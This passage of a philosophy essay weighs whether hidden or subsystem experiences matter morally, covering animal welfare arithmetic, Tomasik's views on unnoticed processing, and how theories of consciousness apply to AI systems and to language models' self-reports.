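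If someone who wants to maximise total welfare concludes that a human in pain matters hundreds of times more than a chicken in similar pain, Fischer and colleagues deny that she should therefore spend her money on people. They cite estimates, without endorsing all of them, suggesting that campaigns for better treatment of chickens do at least 5,000 times as much good per dollar as the best global health charities, if chicken and human welfare count equally. Even if the lowest estimate is ten times too high, the remaining factor of 500 is larger than the difference in subsystems, which is less than 400-fold.

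The same assumptions also apply to much smaller animals. If 10,000 neurons inside a brain are enough for a subject, then 10,000 neurons inside an ant or a mite probably are too. There are about 20 quadrillion ants. The average person carries about two million mites, which together have roughly 1% as many neurons as that person's brain.

Fischer and colleagues think the hypothesis is very probably false, partly because most scientific theories of consciousness only identify features of the brain that go with people's reports. A theorist who says that brains with feature X are conscious really means brains with feature X that can report their experiences, and it is a mistake to apply her theory to a clump of neurons that can't. This is a good objection, and it also limits what such theories can tell us about fish, which can't report their experiences either. But we have other reasons to suspect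 that a fish is conscious, including its ancestry and its behaviour as a whole animal, and no comparable reason to suspect that 10,000 neurons somewhere in the human cortex are.

Fischer and colleagues also argue that functionalism doesn't support the hypothesis. A fruit fly's neurons evolved to keep the fly alive, whereas the same number of neurons in a human brain evolved to make a small contribution to what a person does. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if those human neurons worked together as a fly's do. The human brain probably uses its extra neurons for things like sharper perception and finer categories.

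Even if conscious subsystems exist, it may be hard to act on their behalf. They might have experiences that are neither pleasant nor unpleasant. And if their feelings don't affect behaviour, evolution could not have matched them to the feelings of the person who speaks, so a subsystem might be content while that person is in agony. Fischer and colleagues recommend against basing decisions on the hypothesis for now.

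The possibility still raises a moral question that ordinary hidden qualia do not. Crummett (2022), in *What if We Contain Multiple Morally Relevant Subjects?*, introduces the idea of a "non-agential subject", which exists inside an organism and has morally significant experiences but isn't responsible for at least some of the organism's choices. If a convicted thief contains such a subject, and it suffers when she does, sending her to prison also harms a subject that isn't responsible for the theft.

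### Should we care about processing that nobody notices?

In an essay against higher-order theories, Tomasik (2014) argues that brain processes may matter morally even if nothing in the brain reflects on them. He calls it "overly parochial" to exclude everything that a sufficiently complex process of self-reflection fails to notice. He suspects that we favour reflection because whenever we imagine a feeling from the inside, we are reflecting on it.

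Tomasik asks us to suppose that there are invisible ghosts with brains just like ours, who suffer when we wear green hats and enjoy themselves when we wear red ones. Once we learned this, we should switch to red hats, even though we can't feel what the ghosts feel. He thinks we should extend the same sympathy to processes in our own heads that we know about only from neuroscience.

The ghost story supports taking conscious subsystems seriously more strongly than it supports caring about unnoticed processing. The ghosts have brains just like ours, so they notice their own suffering. We care about them because they are complete subjects, as a disconnected hemisphere might be. The story leaves open whether we should care about a signal that nobody notices, including the ghosts.

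An example that Tomasik takes from Carl Shulman comes closer. Suppose sleeping in a certain place gives you a strong reward that you never notice, so you come to want to sleep there and wouldn't wish to lose that desire. Shulman says the desire isn't mistaken just because you were unaware of the reward. That seems right, but it doesn't show that the reward felt good, because it might be right simply because we respect people's desires, whatever caused them.

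Tomasik and Shiller also mean different things when they say that unnoticed processing might matter. Shiller thinks there is a fact about whether a hidden toothache hurts, and that if it does, it is bad for the person who has it. Tomasik thinks that where we draw the boundary of consciousness is ultimately a question of words and values. In the essay on his website, he follows the signal from a tack in someone's foot until she pulls the tack out, and finds no single point where the pain begins. He considers caring most about the stage when the signal spreads through the brain, and a little about the stages before it. Those earlier stages might include activity in the nerves of the foot, even when a local anaesthetic stops their signals from reaching the brain.

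If Tomasik is right, we couldn't settle whether the nerves count as conscious just by collecting more evidence, because there would be nothing further to discover. He admits his own views waver. In Reducing Suffering's *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, he also says he remains "very unsettled" about whether larger brains should count for more, and that nobody has to accept any particular way of weighting them.

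### Machines

Hidden qualia don't make the indicator features that Muehlhauser finds in short computer programs stronger evidence of consciousness. If we doubt that a program feels pain when it prints "Ouch", we doubt it because the program does so little, and that reason doesn't depend on what people report about their own experiences.

Solms, Grimbly and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent*, discuss a more demanding test, hedonic place preference. An animal shows this preference if it keeps returning to a place where it received something pleasurable but useless to it, such as cocaine. In a straw poll at a 2024 conference on non-human consciousness, the experts present chose this as the single test that provides the most compelling evidence of consciousness. Zebrafish pass it, and Solms and colleagues predict that a fairly simple artificial agent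 of theirs would too, if misleading signals led it to infer that one of its needs was about to be met.

They don't regard this as proof of feeling, since a faulty sensor could produce the same behaviour in an agent that feels nothing. They argue that the agent may plausibly feel something because of the mechanism behind its behaviour. It has no direct information about its own simulated body and has to act on uncertain guesses about which of its needs is most urgent. A higher-order theorist would reply that the agent also needs to represent its own states in the right way, so the dispute about how much machinery experience requires applies here too.

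Patrick Butlin and colleagues set out a different method in 2023 and developed it further in 2025. They derive indicators from neuroscientific theories of human consciousness and look for them in AI systems. Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, calls this the leading approach but points out that the theories sometimes imply contradictory indicators, so the same system could count as conscious on one theory and unconscious on another. Chandaria and colleagues add that the method assumes computational functionalism, the view that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. Some researchers reject this view because they think only living things can be conscious.

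If people can have hidden qualia, they may be wrong when they report no experience. So where a theory's case for requiring some mechanism depends on such reports, an AI system's lack of that mechanism is weaker evidence that it is unconscious. A low score on a list of indicators drawn from such theories should therefore reassure us less than it would if we could trust the reports completely, but this doesn't make current systems likely to be conscious.

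We don't need hidden qualia to explain why a language model's denial that it is conscious is such weak evidence. In March 2026, Comșa asked Google's Gemini 3 Flash whether it was conscious, and it said it wasn't. She thinks this answer very probably reflects how its developers trained it to respond, and that a model's claims to *have* experiences would be just as unreliable. The discount argument starts from people whose reports we normally trust, but we don't start out trusting a language model's reports.
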